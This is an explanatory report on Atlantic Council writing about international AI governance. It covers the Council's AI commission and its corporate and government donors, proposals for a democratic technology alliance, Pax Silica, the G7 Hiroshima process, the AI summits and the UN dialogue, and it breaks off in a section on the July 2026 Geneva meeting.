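# The Atlantic Council on international AI governance

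## The Atlantic Council and the international forums it writes about

The Atlantic Council is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, DC, whose staff and fellows write on foreign policy, security, economics and technology. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026*, it was founded in 1961 after Secretary of State Dean Rusk urged a group of guests to create an independent voice in support of the transatlantic alliance. In *Our mission and values*, the Council describes its purpose as promoting "constructive leadership and engagement in international affairs", with the Atlantic community in the central role. Its slogan is "shaping the global future together".

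International AI governance is one of many subjects the Atlantic Council covers. It consists of the rules, standards and agreements governments use to try to manage AI across borders. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model may be ordinary two years later, so an agreement on frontier AI would apply to a changing set of models and, at any moment, to the small number of companies able to build them.

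### The parts of the Council that write on AI

No single center at the Atlantic Council is responsible for its work on international AI governance. The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security approaches the subject through defense and grand strategy. Matthew Kroenig was the center's vice president and senior director when MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, announced a partnership with the Council. He coauthored *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022), a plan for leading democracies to coordinate their technology policy, with Ash Jain.

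The Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Center* page describes the center, which houses the Council's AI commission, as a bridge between technologists and policymakers. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) became known for exposing disinformation and documenting human rights abuses. Its Democracy + Tech Initiative studies how people fund, build and govern technology, and how this affects open societies. In 2021, the initiative's director, Rose Jackson, argued before the US Senate for a rights-based approach and for coordination with other countries, companies and civil society (DFRLab, *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate*, 2021). The Council now lists the Lab and the initiative as two of its five technology programs, alongside the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative and the Capacity Building Initiative.

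The Europe Center has a broader mission, which the Atlantic Council's *Programs & Centers* page describes as promoting "transatlantic leadership and a strong Europe". This includes AI wherever Washington and Brussels regulate the same companies. Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and chief executive, has written repeatedly about AI in 2026 in his weekly column, *Inflection Points*. In the winter of 2025–26, the Atlantic Council's AI page also carried pieces on Ukraine's land drones, AI training data from Africa, cloud security and the Indian labor market for AI talent.

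### Who answers for a publication

Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Atlantic Council "does not adopt or advocate positions on particular matters", and every publication represents its authors' views. Positions therefore need to be attributed to authors by name. Attributing them to the Council is nearly always wrong and hides the disagreements that make its writing on AI worth comparing.

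Attributed views also need a date. In his Atlantic Council column of June 1, 2026, Kempe described a "generational struggle" over the future of AI between the United States and its partners on one side and authoritarian states such as China and Russia on the other. By September 14, in *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), he wanted the threat of frontier AI at the top of the agenda when the US and Chinese presidents met. These views are compatible, since rivals do negotiate, but a reader who knew only the June column would misjudge what Kempe was asking for in September.

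The policy determines who controls a text, but it doesn't make the Council's writers a neutral sample of opinion. People who join an institution with this mission are likely to favor American leadership and alliances before they write about AI, and most of their disagreements are about how to use them.

### The AI commission

Views connected with the GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence are the hardest to attribute correctly. The Atlantic Council (2025) announced the commission on November 5, 2025 as its "flagship initiative to shape the global AI agenda". An earlier GeoTech Commission ran from 2021 to 2023 and focused on technology leadership, supply chains and global health security.

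The co-chairs of the new one are Ron Ash, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, and Kemba Walden, president of the Paladin Global Institute and a member of the Council's board. The honorary co-chairs are Senators Todd Young and John Hickenlooper and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Suzan DelBene, two from each party. Graham Brookie, who runs the Council's technology programs, is executive director.

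Nineteen commissioners, including Brookie, sit below them. Thirteen work for companies that build, sell or depend on AI and the equipment behind it, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Three come from the Council. The remaining three are a consultant, a law firm partner and the head of the Mozilla Foundation. Kempe, one of the commissioners, said the members' companies were together worth nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the US stock market. No commissioner came from an allied government or a university, although the commission took briefings from outside experts.

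The commission's six areas are innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies and partners. On the commission's page, *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Atlantic Council staff explain the choice by saying that each area is necessary and none is sufficient alone. In their account, energy allows AI to grow, supply chains give access to parts, talent makes deployment possible, innovation sets the pace, government shapes standards and adoption, and allies extend American influence abroad.

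The final report, *US leadership in the age of AI*, came out on June 1, 2026, after eight months of work. It starts from American competitiveness and treats international governance as one of the things competitiveness requires. The commissioners described their recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive". They asked for a long-term national AI strategy, a scorecard to measure progress, and an AI stack that the United States would build with its allies, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.

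The commission attributes the report's findings to its collective deliberations and asks readers not to assign them to any individual commissioner or institution. Council staff and contributors wrote the chapters under their own names, with Coley Felt and Ryan Pan writing on governance and Mark Scott and Ryan Pan on allies. It is fair to credit the report's views to the commission as a body or to the people who wrote the relevant chapter. Anthropic and Microsoft each had an executive on the commission, but that does not mean either company endorsed the report.

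### Who pays

The Council names its donors every year and sorts them by gift size. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists eight companies or groups whose executives sit on the AI commission, including the employers of both co-chairs.

| Donor | Cash support in 2025 | Person on the AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $500,000–$999,999 | Dave Levy |
| Accenture | $250,000–$499,999 | Ron Ash, co-chair |
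| Google | $250,000–$499,999 | Markham Erickson |
| Meta | $100,000–$249,999 | Molly Montgomery |
| Microsoft | $100,000–$249,999 | Amanda Craig Deckard |
| Paladin Capital Group | $100,000–$249,999 | Kemba Walden, co-chair |
| Snowflake | $100,000–$249,999 | Sridhar Ramaswamy |
| NVIDIA | $50,000–$99,999 | Ned Finkle |

Amazon's parent company gave between $100,000 and $249,999 in addition to its cloud division's gift. Anthropic, AMD, Cisco and Salesforce had commissioners but are not on the 2025 donor list, so a seat did not depend on a publicly listed donation. The list covers only cash, and some large donors are anonymous.

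Company donations also change considerably from year to year. The Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) lists Meta in the top band, $1 million or more, and Google in the band below. Both had dropped to lower bands by 2025.

Governments with an interest in AI rules also give money. The embassy of the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large AI data centers with American chips, gave at least $1 million in 2025, as did the US Departments of State and Defense. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first AI summit, gave at least $500,000. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, gave between $250,000 and $499,999 through its representative office in Washington. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses the government's center for testing AI models, gave a smaller sum. No Chinese government body is on the list. Coefficient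 Giving, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, is in the top band, so not all the money comes from donors who want lighter rules.

When the Atlantic Council accepts a contribution of $250 or more, it writes into the acceptance letter that it keeps control of the content. If the donor is a government outside the United States, the Council also discloses the gift, tries not to let one project depend on one government, and will not let a government pay for a report on itself or on its bilateral relations. A government may still help fund work on international AI rules that would apply to it along with everyone else. The Council defends taking such money by describing these donors as allies and partners of the United States.

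A conference in Washington on June 27, 2024 illustrates what a corporate partner can get from the relationship. The GeoTech Center held it with Amazon Web Services under the title "An allied approach in the age of AI". According to the Atlantic Council's agenda, Kempe opened the day and then interviewed Dave Levy, the Amazon vice president who sells cloud services to governments. Diplomats from Japan, Italy and Britain later discussed with a State Department official how allies might align their AI rules. Another Amazon executive, Michael Greenwald, moderated the last panel, on preventing misuse, whose speakers included Anthropic's head of global affairs.

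According to the Atlantic Council's account of the event, Levy called for industry and government to set guardrails together and said his company's cloud could help America's partners. Alessandro Gonzales of the Italian embassy warned that AI could widen inequality between countries and said that governing it would take more than governments and companies. Sixteen months later Levy joined the AI commission, whose report includes thanks to Greenwald for his contribution.

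Companies that AI rules would bind help fund the Atlantic Council, appear at its events beside officials who write those rules, and sit on the commission that advises Congress and the White House. This is good evidence that they have access. The donor lists can't show whether a donor has changed an author's conclusion, because they record gifts to the whole Council rather than to particular projects. In December 2025, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a GeoTech author and later an editor of the commission's report, argued in a Council dispatch that exporting advanced chips to China endangers America's lead in AI. That argument runs against the interests of NVIDIA, a donor with a seat on the commission, whose business depends on such chips. A single article can't rule out subtler influence, such as over which projects get funded. It is sensible to judge each argument on its merits and to look more closely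 at recommendations that benefit donors, as a call to sell American cloud services and chips to allies plainly does.

### The forums

Council authors write mainly about four sets of international meetings and institutions. None of them can make binding law on AI.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is voluntary and sets no penalties for companies that don't follow it.

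The AI summits have no fixed membership, because each host government chooses whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, which both the United States and China attended. The next three were in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Governments sign declarations and companies make pledges at the summits, but courts cannot enforce them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of about forty mostly wealthy democracies and does not include China. Its members adopted AI principles in 2019, and some non-member countries have since joined them. The principles commit governments politically but not legally.

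The UN General Assembly, where nearly every state has a seat, created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without prescribing policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, and neither can impose obligations on states or companies.

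No forum can compel anyone, so much of the disagreement among Council authors is about who should take part. Jain and Kroenig want leading democracies to agree on rules among themselves and then approach China and other autocracies as a bloc. Others would work through summits, standards bodies and the United Nations. Konstantinos Komaitis takes a position close to theirs. In December 2025 he warned that the G20, the group of major economies that includes China, was moving ahead on AI governance and might leave the United States out. Kempe, in his Atlantic Council column of September 14, 2026, gave priority to direct talks between Washington and Beijing on frontier AI.

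## The case for democracies agreeing on AI rules first

Jain and Kroenig make this case most fully in their report of June 13, 2022. They begin by arguing that the United Nations and other bodies open to every state have achieved less than they could, partly because autocracies that break international rules also obstruct the bodies that uphold them. They conclude that powerful democracies need institutions of their own.

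Jain and Kroenig argue that the first three industrial revolutions, which began in the West, gave democracies several centuries of global leadership. They expect whichever country or group of countries first masters AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and related fields to gain a similar lead in wealth, weapons and the power to set rules. China could get there first through heavy investment and, they say, large-scale theft of intellectual property. The United States can't be sure of winning alone, but together with its closest democratic partners it has nearly 60 percent of world output, compared with 16 percent for China. Jain and Kroenig therefore argue that the democracies should organize.

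The appeal to history is the weakest part of this argument. The United States led the digital revolution, yet the authors quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calling China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. If American leadership in computing didn't keep China from becoming a peer in AI, American leadership in AI may not last either.

The partners they have in mind come from an earlier proposal. *From the G7 to a D-10* (Jain, Kroenig and colleagues, 2021) called for a formal group of ten: the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and the European Union. Candidates had to share a strategic outlook and have global influence. India, South Africa and Brazil might join later if doubts about their outlook eased. The idea dates from a 2008 dialogue between American and Canadian policy planners, and the Atlantic Council has hosted D-10 meetings of officials and experts since 2015.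 Technology was one item on a long agenda that included trade, climate and nuclear proliferation. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, invited several of the candidates to the 2021 G7 summit, but Britain put off its reported plan to turn the G7 into a D-10.

### What the alliance would do

The 2022 report narrows the agenda to technology and proposes a Democratic Technology Alliance (DTA) with three lines of effort. One is to strengthen innovation among members, who would run joint research projects, consider a minimum level of research spending, and pool data for training AI to offset the advantage China gets from its huge population and weak privacy law. Members would also gradually align their regulations and move supply chains out of China and Russia. Defense ministries might agree to buy only systems whose chips are made in democracies.

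Members would also try to limit what the authors regard as unfair Chinese practices by aligning their export controls, their screening of foreign investment, their limits on investing in Chinese technology and their laws against economic espionage. Joint action matters because if the United States refuses to sell China a sensitive machine and another democracy sells it, the refusal costs American firms money and achieves little. This is the report's best argument for an alliance, and it holds whether or not early leaders in a technology keep their advantage.

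The remaining line of effort is to write rules and norms for new technologies, including AI.

The D-10 would have permanent seats. Israel, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and India could take part depending on the subject, and the alliance could also work with companies and non-democracies where useful. Senior officials would draft a charter, and leaders could announce the DTA at a G7 summit. Each member would then open a national office for technology cooperation, and ministers would meet at least once a year. Jain and Kroenig propose no voting rule and no penalty for members that ignore their agreements, so the DTA would work more like the G7 than a treaty organization.

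### Agree first, then approach China

The alliance would make rules in two phases. Leading democracies would first agree among themselves, in close coordination with industry. Their combined market and regulatory power could then turn the agreement into a global standard. In the second phase, they would approach China, Russia and other powers to find out whether wider rules were possible. Jain and Kroenig think such talks could be useful even if they produced no agreement.

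They reject the reverse order, in which Washington and Beijing settle rules and then bring in everyone else, for two reasons. The two governments may be too far apart to agree on anything meaningful, and the United States would bargain from a stronger position if other democracies already backed it.

The bargaining argument is plausible where members control something China wants, such as access to their markets. It also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Ten members who have already compromised on a text will be reluctant to reopen it, so China would be asked to accept rules it had no part in writing. Beijing would have an easy reason to refuse, because Chinese policy papers have consistently named the United Nations as the main venue for AI governance and called for a larger role for developing countries, according to Camp and Bachman (2025) in *Challenges and Opportunities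 for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories.

Jain and Kroenig are also inconsistent about timing. Their summary describes a "two-track path", which could mean talking to China all along, while the main text describes "two distinct phases". The most workable reading is that democracies keep talking to China throughout but agree on a text among themselves before agreeing on one with Beijing.

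Their passage on AI norms covers weapons that select and kill people without human involvement, the use of AI in nuclear command, and facial recognition in state surveillance. It consists largely of questions. Its one proposal is that the DTA coordinate existing work, such as the OECD's AI principles and NATO's 2021 AI strategy, with the aim of setting global norms. The passage doesn't mention general-purpose models, safety testing before release, or the danger that people could lose control of advanced systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. The DTA offers a procedure that could be applied to frontier AI today, but it contains no rules on the subject.

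### The objections

Jain and Kroenig answer three objections. One is that an alliance of democracies would polarize the world further. They reply that the world "is already polarized" and that democracies can organize while still dealing with rivals through the UN and the G20. This doesn't meet the objection, since a divided world can become more divided. The DTA's restrictions on Chinese investment and purchases would probably add to the division. In 2021 Jain and colleagues wrote that the D-10 was not directed at containing China, but it is hard to say the same of the DTA, which devotes a whole line of effort to Chinese practices. A better defense would be that the restrictions are worth the friction. Konstantinos Komaitis, who favors wider forums, has warned against exclusionary blocs.

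A more serious objection is that norms won't work if a major producer of the technology has no say in them. The authors answer that democracies should make every effort to include China but can't wait for it, and that their norms would at least govern members and might deter misuse elsewhere. This answer is stronger for product rules than for limits on weapons. A Chinese company that wants to sell cameras or software in Europe, Japan and the United States has a reason to meet their standards, so democracies can start setting those rules without China. Limits on autonomous weapons need China's agreement, because its army has no such reason to accept them and democracies that limited their own weapons alone would worry about falling behind.

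The last objection is that smaller coalitions, each working on one technology, would get more done. Jain and Kroenig partly concede this, saying the DTA would coordinate such groups and fill gaps between them without replacing them. That is reasonable, but it leaves the alliance with a modest role, and governments would have to decide whether the coordination was worth another set of offices and ministerial meetings.

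Similar plans had already met outside criticism. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, examined proposals for a "T-10" or "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise*. He wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations when Joe Biden was president-elect, more than a year before the DTA report. He thought such a group would try to do too much. Blocking China's technical progress calls for intelligence sharing and export controls, while promoting democratic norms calls for diplomacy, and a group that took on both might do neither well. He also noted that a group of rich democracies would leave out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices would affect how far Chinese technology spread. Europe and the United States disagreed about privacy and regulation, and Americans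 disagreed among themselves. Feldstein suggested a looser, broader coalition might work better.

The DTA partly addresses this by giving the European Union a seat, which matters because, as Feldstein noted, EU governments have handed many of their powers over digital policy to Brussels. But its agenda is as broad as the ones he criticized, with norms for seven fields from AI to hypersonic missiles. Only one of the five additional partners it names, India, is a developing country, so the countries that China courts hardest would still have no part in writing the rules.

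### A test: human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is one of the few AI issues that Jain and Kroenig name, and the United States and China have since reached an understanding on it. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed at their meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the same point appeared in China's official summary. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

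The understanding came out of direct talks between the two governments. Biden and Xi had agreed on AI talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Camp and Bachman recount that the meeting produced little. American officials complained of China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained of American restrictions. But six months later the two presidents agreed on the nuclear point.

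Three democracies had moved before Washington and Beijing did, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that the two are too far apart. In July 2022, a few weeks after the DTA report came out, the United States, Britain and France promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. American officials later urged China and Russia to make the same promise. This is the order Jain and Kroenig recommend, although the group was made up of three nuclear powers and had nothing to do with the D-10. There is also no good evidence that British and French support changed Xi's mind.

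The three democracies had originally promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. That promise would cover at least some of the systems used to warn a president that an attack is under way. The later Lima text is narrower and covers only the decision itself. Neither text provides for inspections.

A related effort went worse for the democracies-first approach. In November 2023 the United States launched a broad political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Camp and Bachman say 55 countries endorsed. China declined to sign, but a year later the United States got a much smaller promise from China by dealing with it directly.

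Bilateral talks have since produced another statement. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. Euronews reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI on the same trip, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

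Jain and Kroenig were too pessimistic about agreement on narrow military dangers that both governments fear. We can infer much less from these episodes about facial recognition, where the dispute is over how a state may treat its own citizens and a shared rule is harder to imagine. Democracies have a stronger reason to agree on rules first in that area. Kempe's call in September 2026 for US–China talks makes most sense if frontier AI is more like nuclear command than surveillance.

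### From a democratic alliance to an allied AI stack

By 2026, Council authors who wanted democracies to work together faced a new problem because many of America's partners no longer trusted it. In *Allies and partners*, their chapter of the AI commission's report, Scott and Pan (2026) find that other governments are skeptical of American intentions at a time when Washington has involved itself in territorial disputes. Some fear that the United States could use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems built on its technology and force a diplomatic concession.

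As evidence of this fear, Scott and Pan point to what governments are doing in the name of digital sovereignty, the aim of controlling the data, infrastructure and AI systems a country depends on. Some governments require companies to keep data in the country, and some want to use public contracts to favor domestic suppliers. The European Commission has proposed a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Scott and Pan don't cite a survey or a named official, and they say that as of early 2026 a real move away from American infrastructure was "more a risk than a reality".

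Scott and Pan propose an allied AI stack. They think it would be a mistake to offer partners only American products, and they note that the United States is weak in chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals. Allies could supply what it lacks. This might also ease the fear of a kill switch, though Scott and Pan don't explain how. If American data centers needed Korean memory and Dutch machinery, cutting off an ally would hurt the United States too.

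Several of their recommendations would put this into practice:

- **Exports.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells agencies to plan an "AI global alliance" to align export controls. Scott and Pan want the administration to set it up, along with a shared framework for exporting AI. Products would have to meet safety and security standards that the United States wrote with its partners, and technical controls would let buyers verify that they did.
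- **Diplomacy.** AI attachés at important American embassies would argue for policies that help sell American and allied AI. A White House program that sends technical workers to developing countries, the Tech Prosperity Corps, would deploy allied products as well as American ones.
- **Data.** The United States and its partners would write common standards for classifying, evaluating and sharing data, including the data used to train models. Countries could then share sensitive data while keeping verifiable control over who sees it.
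- **Public institutions.** Research consortia, standards bodies, civil society networks and fellowships would give allies a share in running the technology.

The attachés would promote the products of companies represented on the commission. The data standards are easier to defend, because they would let governments cooperate even when they don't fully trust one another.

Scott and Pan also advise Washington to talk less about American superiority and more about reliability. Messaging is a weak remedy if allies fear a power the United States really has. Two other proposals in the chapter address that fear more directly: joint contingency plans and better assurances that services will continue through a political crisis. An ally will want to know who could order a shutdown and how its hospitals and ministries would keep running during one.

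The chapter is mainly about who builds and sells AI, though it has a separate finding on AI safety and security. Jain and Kroenig wanted democracies to agree on norms and take them to China, whereas Scott and Pan want allies to build a system attractive enough that other countries choose it over China's.

### The comparison with the nuclear treaty

Scott and Pan cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an example of what a common purpose could achieve. They say 59 states signed it under American leadership to prevent nuclear war, and they use it to support a call for unity with allies against Chinese influence.

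The treaty is a poor precedent for that. The United States and the Soviet Union were its main drafters. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, where other countries pressed for changes, and both signed the treaty the next year. The two hostile powers agreed because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Their approach was close to the one Jain and Kroenig reject, in which the two leading rivals settle the main terms and then bring in the rest of the world.

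Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The five recognized nuclear powers, which include Russia and China, have not met their disarmament obligation, according to LCNP (2022), a group of American lawyers who campaign for disarmament. If a similar treaty were proposed for AI, countries without frontier AI companies could reasonably ask what they would get in return for accepting limits, and how they could be sure of getting it.

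### Pax Silica

The coalition that governments have actually built, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Trisha Ray assessed it in April 2026 in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

Ray counts eleven signatories and thinks Washington chose them mainly for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and money. The two Gulf states are monarchies, so democracy is not a condition of entry. Taiwan takes part without signing, as does the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines print advanced chips. The European Union is a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. France, Germany, Italy and Canada are not among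 the members Ray names.

She sees advantages in this design. Earlier American policy treated each layer of the stack separately, so a country could be favored in one and second-rate in another. India, Singapore and the Emirates objected when the Biden administration's 2025 chip rules put them in a lower tier. Pax Silica covers the whole stack, and its stated goal is a shared economic order, not just the exclusion of China.

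Ray wants three additions. A fund would help mineral-producing countries refine their own ores, because Australia and India can't supply everything the members need. An agreement on skilled workers would let engineers move between member countries. Common standards would make products ready for sale across the coalition, which could in effect become a single regulatory zone for AI. Of the three, standards are closest to the DTA, and Pax Silica doesn't yet have them. In *Pax Silica*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Cytera argues more basically that the coalition needs clear membership criteria, defined duties for partners and specific joint projects.

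Ray's article also suggests that allied doubts about American intentions have some basis. In February 2026 a White House official announced a plan to bring partner countries' companies into the American AI stack. Scott and Pan describe the plan as part of the export program, but Ray reports that the Commerce Department's guidance on AI exports, published the next month, didn't mention it, and that foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join the export consortia.

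Governments have not created the DTA. It has no charter, there is no D-10 technology ministerial, and Scott and Pan were still asking for an AI alliance four years after Jain and Kroenig proposed theirs. Governments have taken up parts of the plan in smaller groups. The United States coordinated its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, which supports the objection that a few countries with the right capabilities can move faster than a broad alliance. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is the nearest equivalent on norms, but it has not led to a joint approach to China.

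## The case for summits, shared standards and the United Nations

Jain and Kroenig wanted democracies to build a new institution, but other Council authors have mostly asked what governments could achieve through the meetings they already hold. They first suggested technical steps, arguing that countries with different laws could still agree on what their terms mean and how to test a model.

### Shared terms and shared tests

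In the week of October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the G7 published the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit. In *AI governance on a global stage*, Courtney Lang (2023) compared the three texts for the GeoTech Center. All three favored a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for AI that could do more harm. The G7 principles and the declaration commit to this explicitly, while the order implied it by putting duties on developers of the most powerful models. Lang wanted the US government to explain why those duties suited the risk.

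The texts also relied on testing, especially red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team attacks its own organization's systems to see if it can break in. Lang noticed that AI policymakers were using the term more broadly, for almost any search for a model's flaws. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming and required developers of powerful models to give the government their results. Lang warned policymakers not to depend on red-teaming alone and wanted developers to combine it with public disclosures, impact assessments and controls on the data that goes into a model. This was good advice, because testers mostly find the faults they look for, and a clean result is little help in predicting how a hospital or a police force will use the model.

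Lang put most hope in international technical standards. A law may require a developer to test a model without specifying how. If two countries with different laws accept the same testing standard, the developer can run the test once and show the result to both regulators. Lang wanted governments to take their national guidelines to international bodies, such as the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes AI standards, and to map one standard onto another so that companies could see where they overlap. Even if two governments agree on how to measure a risk, they may still disagree about how much of it to accept.

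Governments also need shared definitions. The order defined powerful models partly by the computing power used to train them, the declaration by comparison with the best existing models, and the G7 principles mainly by example. In *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, written for the Europe Center, Andrijanič and Lawler (2023) said governments didn't even agree on what "risk-based" meant. They suggested as a model the Trade and Technology Council, a forum where American and EU officials had agreed on 65 AI definitions and were asking outside groups to comment. They thought a common vocabulary would let governments measure and manage risks together, even without identical legal systems, and that other allies could adopt it.

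The standards have since fared better than the legal duties. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the requirement to share red-teaming results, which Lang had called perhaps the strongest obligation to come out of that week. The US AI Safety Institute, announced the same week, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still convenes an international network of similar institutes, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit from Brookings, another Washington think tank.

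### Beyond prescribing rules

Andrijanič and Lawler also thought the transatlantic governments were talking too much to one another. They wrote that countries in the Global South tend to see AI as a chance for economic growth. To win those countries' support for a common approach, Europe and the United States would have to offer more than rules, including help in using AI for health care, education, food security and climate change. They suggested that a country in the Global South host a future summit, as India did in February 2026.

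The Atlantic Council has run a program with a similar aim, AI Connect, for which the State Department gave its GeoTech Center a grant. *About AI Connect* describes the program as a way to help low- and middle-income countries take part in international discussions of AI. It consists of monthly webinars, regional workshops with visits to local developers, and money for travel to conferences. The webinars teach AI policy in line with the OECD's principles, so they are still close to prescribing rules. The travel money may do more, because it lets officials attend conferences where they can disagree in person.

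Webinars and plane tickets can help countries join discussions of AI governance, but taking part may not be enough to give them influence. In *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, Konstantinos Komaitis and Hickock (2025) reported on a Geneva workshop that the Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative held with two partners. They concluded that countries without computing power, research money or technical infrastructure can't shape AI governance to suit their own priorities.

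### The Hiroshima process since 2023

When the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, Steven Tiell, a fellow at the GeoTech Center, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* (2023): "Make no mistake, regulation is coming." The process instead produced a voluntary code of eleven actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly on them and marking where content came from.

The main addition has been a reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD opened a website where organizations publish their own accounts of how they carry out the eleven actions. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a record kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, lists 17 organizations in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School. By May 2026 the number had reached 25. Having leading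 developers report in the same format is useful, but adding eight organizations in a year is slow growth when organizations only have to submit a report.

Japan has meanwhile taken the process well beyond the G7. In May 2024 it started a Friends Group for countries that support the effort, and by March 2026 the group included 66 countries and regions. Thirty-four of them attended a meeting in Tokyo that month, and nine sent ministers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). At the meeting, the OECD announced a pilot of a revised reporting system.

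The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) also adopted an action plan in Tokyo. The group's members and 38 partner organizations promise workshops, seminars and websites, and the World Bank and Japan promise an academy to build AI skills. Everything in the plan is voluntary, and several companies only describe what they already do, such as Autodesk's published transparency cards and Anthropic's existing safety reports. The most practical item is a plan by Japan and Singapore to compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Lang recommended this kind of mapping, which could let a company prepare much of its paperwork for both at once.

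CAIDP belongs to the partner group but thinks the process is too weak. It told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection, and it asked for enforceable rules. At the 2026 G7 summit, the heads of AI companies proposed a common framework for setting standards and offered to share some oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards can be enforced.

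### Komaitis on New Delhi

Komaitis makes the Council's fullest case for the United Nations. He is a resident senior fellow at the Democracy + Tech Initiative, lives in Geneva and used to work at the Internet Society, according to his DFRLab profile, *Konstantinos Komaitis*. He wants AI policy to work in a similar way to internet policy, which has a tradition of "multistakeholder" governance, in which engineers, companies and civil society groups take part alongside governments.

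DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (March 3, 2026) looks back at the New Delhi summit and ahead to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July. The article credits the summit with giving African, Asian and Latin American countries a central place and directing attention to health, farming and schools. It treats more than $250 billion in investment pledges as a sign that these countries were becoming builders and regulators of AI as well as customers. It also says the New Delhi Declaration gave governments widely supported principles on sharing AI's benefits and broadening access to it.

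He faults the declaration for leaving out enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and any way to deal with bias, abusive surveillance or lost jobs. He also concedes that the summits were not designed to produce binding rules. Their successes have been practical, such as the AI safety institute that Britain set up around the Bletchley meeting.

He was most surprised that the declaration mentioned neither the Global Dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel, although governments had created both only six months earlier. He saw a risk that the summits and the UN would develop separately and repeat each other's work. Switzerland could help prevent this because it will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, where the UN has many of its technology offices.

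About ninety governments and organizations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. Sources differ on the exact number. Komaitis gives 89, while Brookings, writing nine days later, says the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations", which could mean a total of 91 or 92.

### What Geneva produced

The Global Dialogue met on July 6 and 7, 2026. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions beforehand and counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The scientific panel presented a preliminary report. El Salvador and Estonia, the co-chairs, later published a summary of points on which they saw governments converging: AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks, large gaps in computing power and skills persist, human rights need protection, especially for children, and no government or company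 can govern AI alone. Governments did not negotiate the summary.

Komaitis had set the meeting five tasks.

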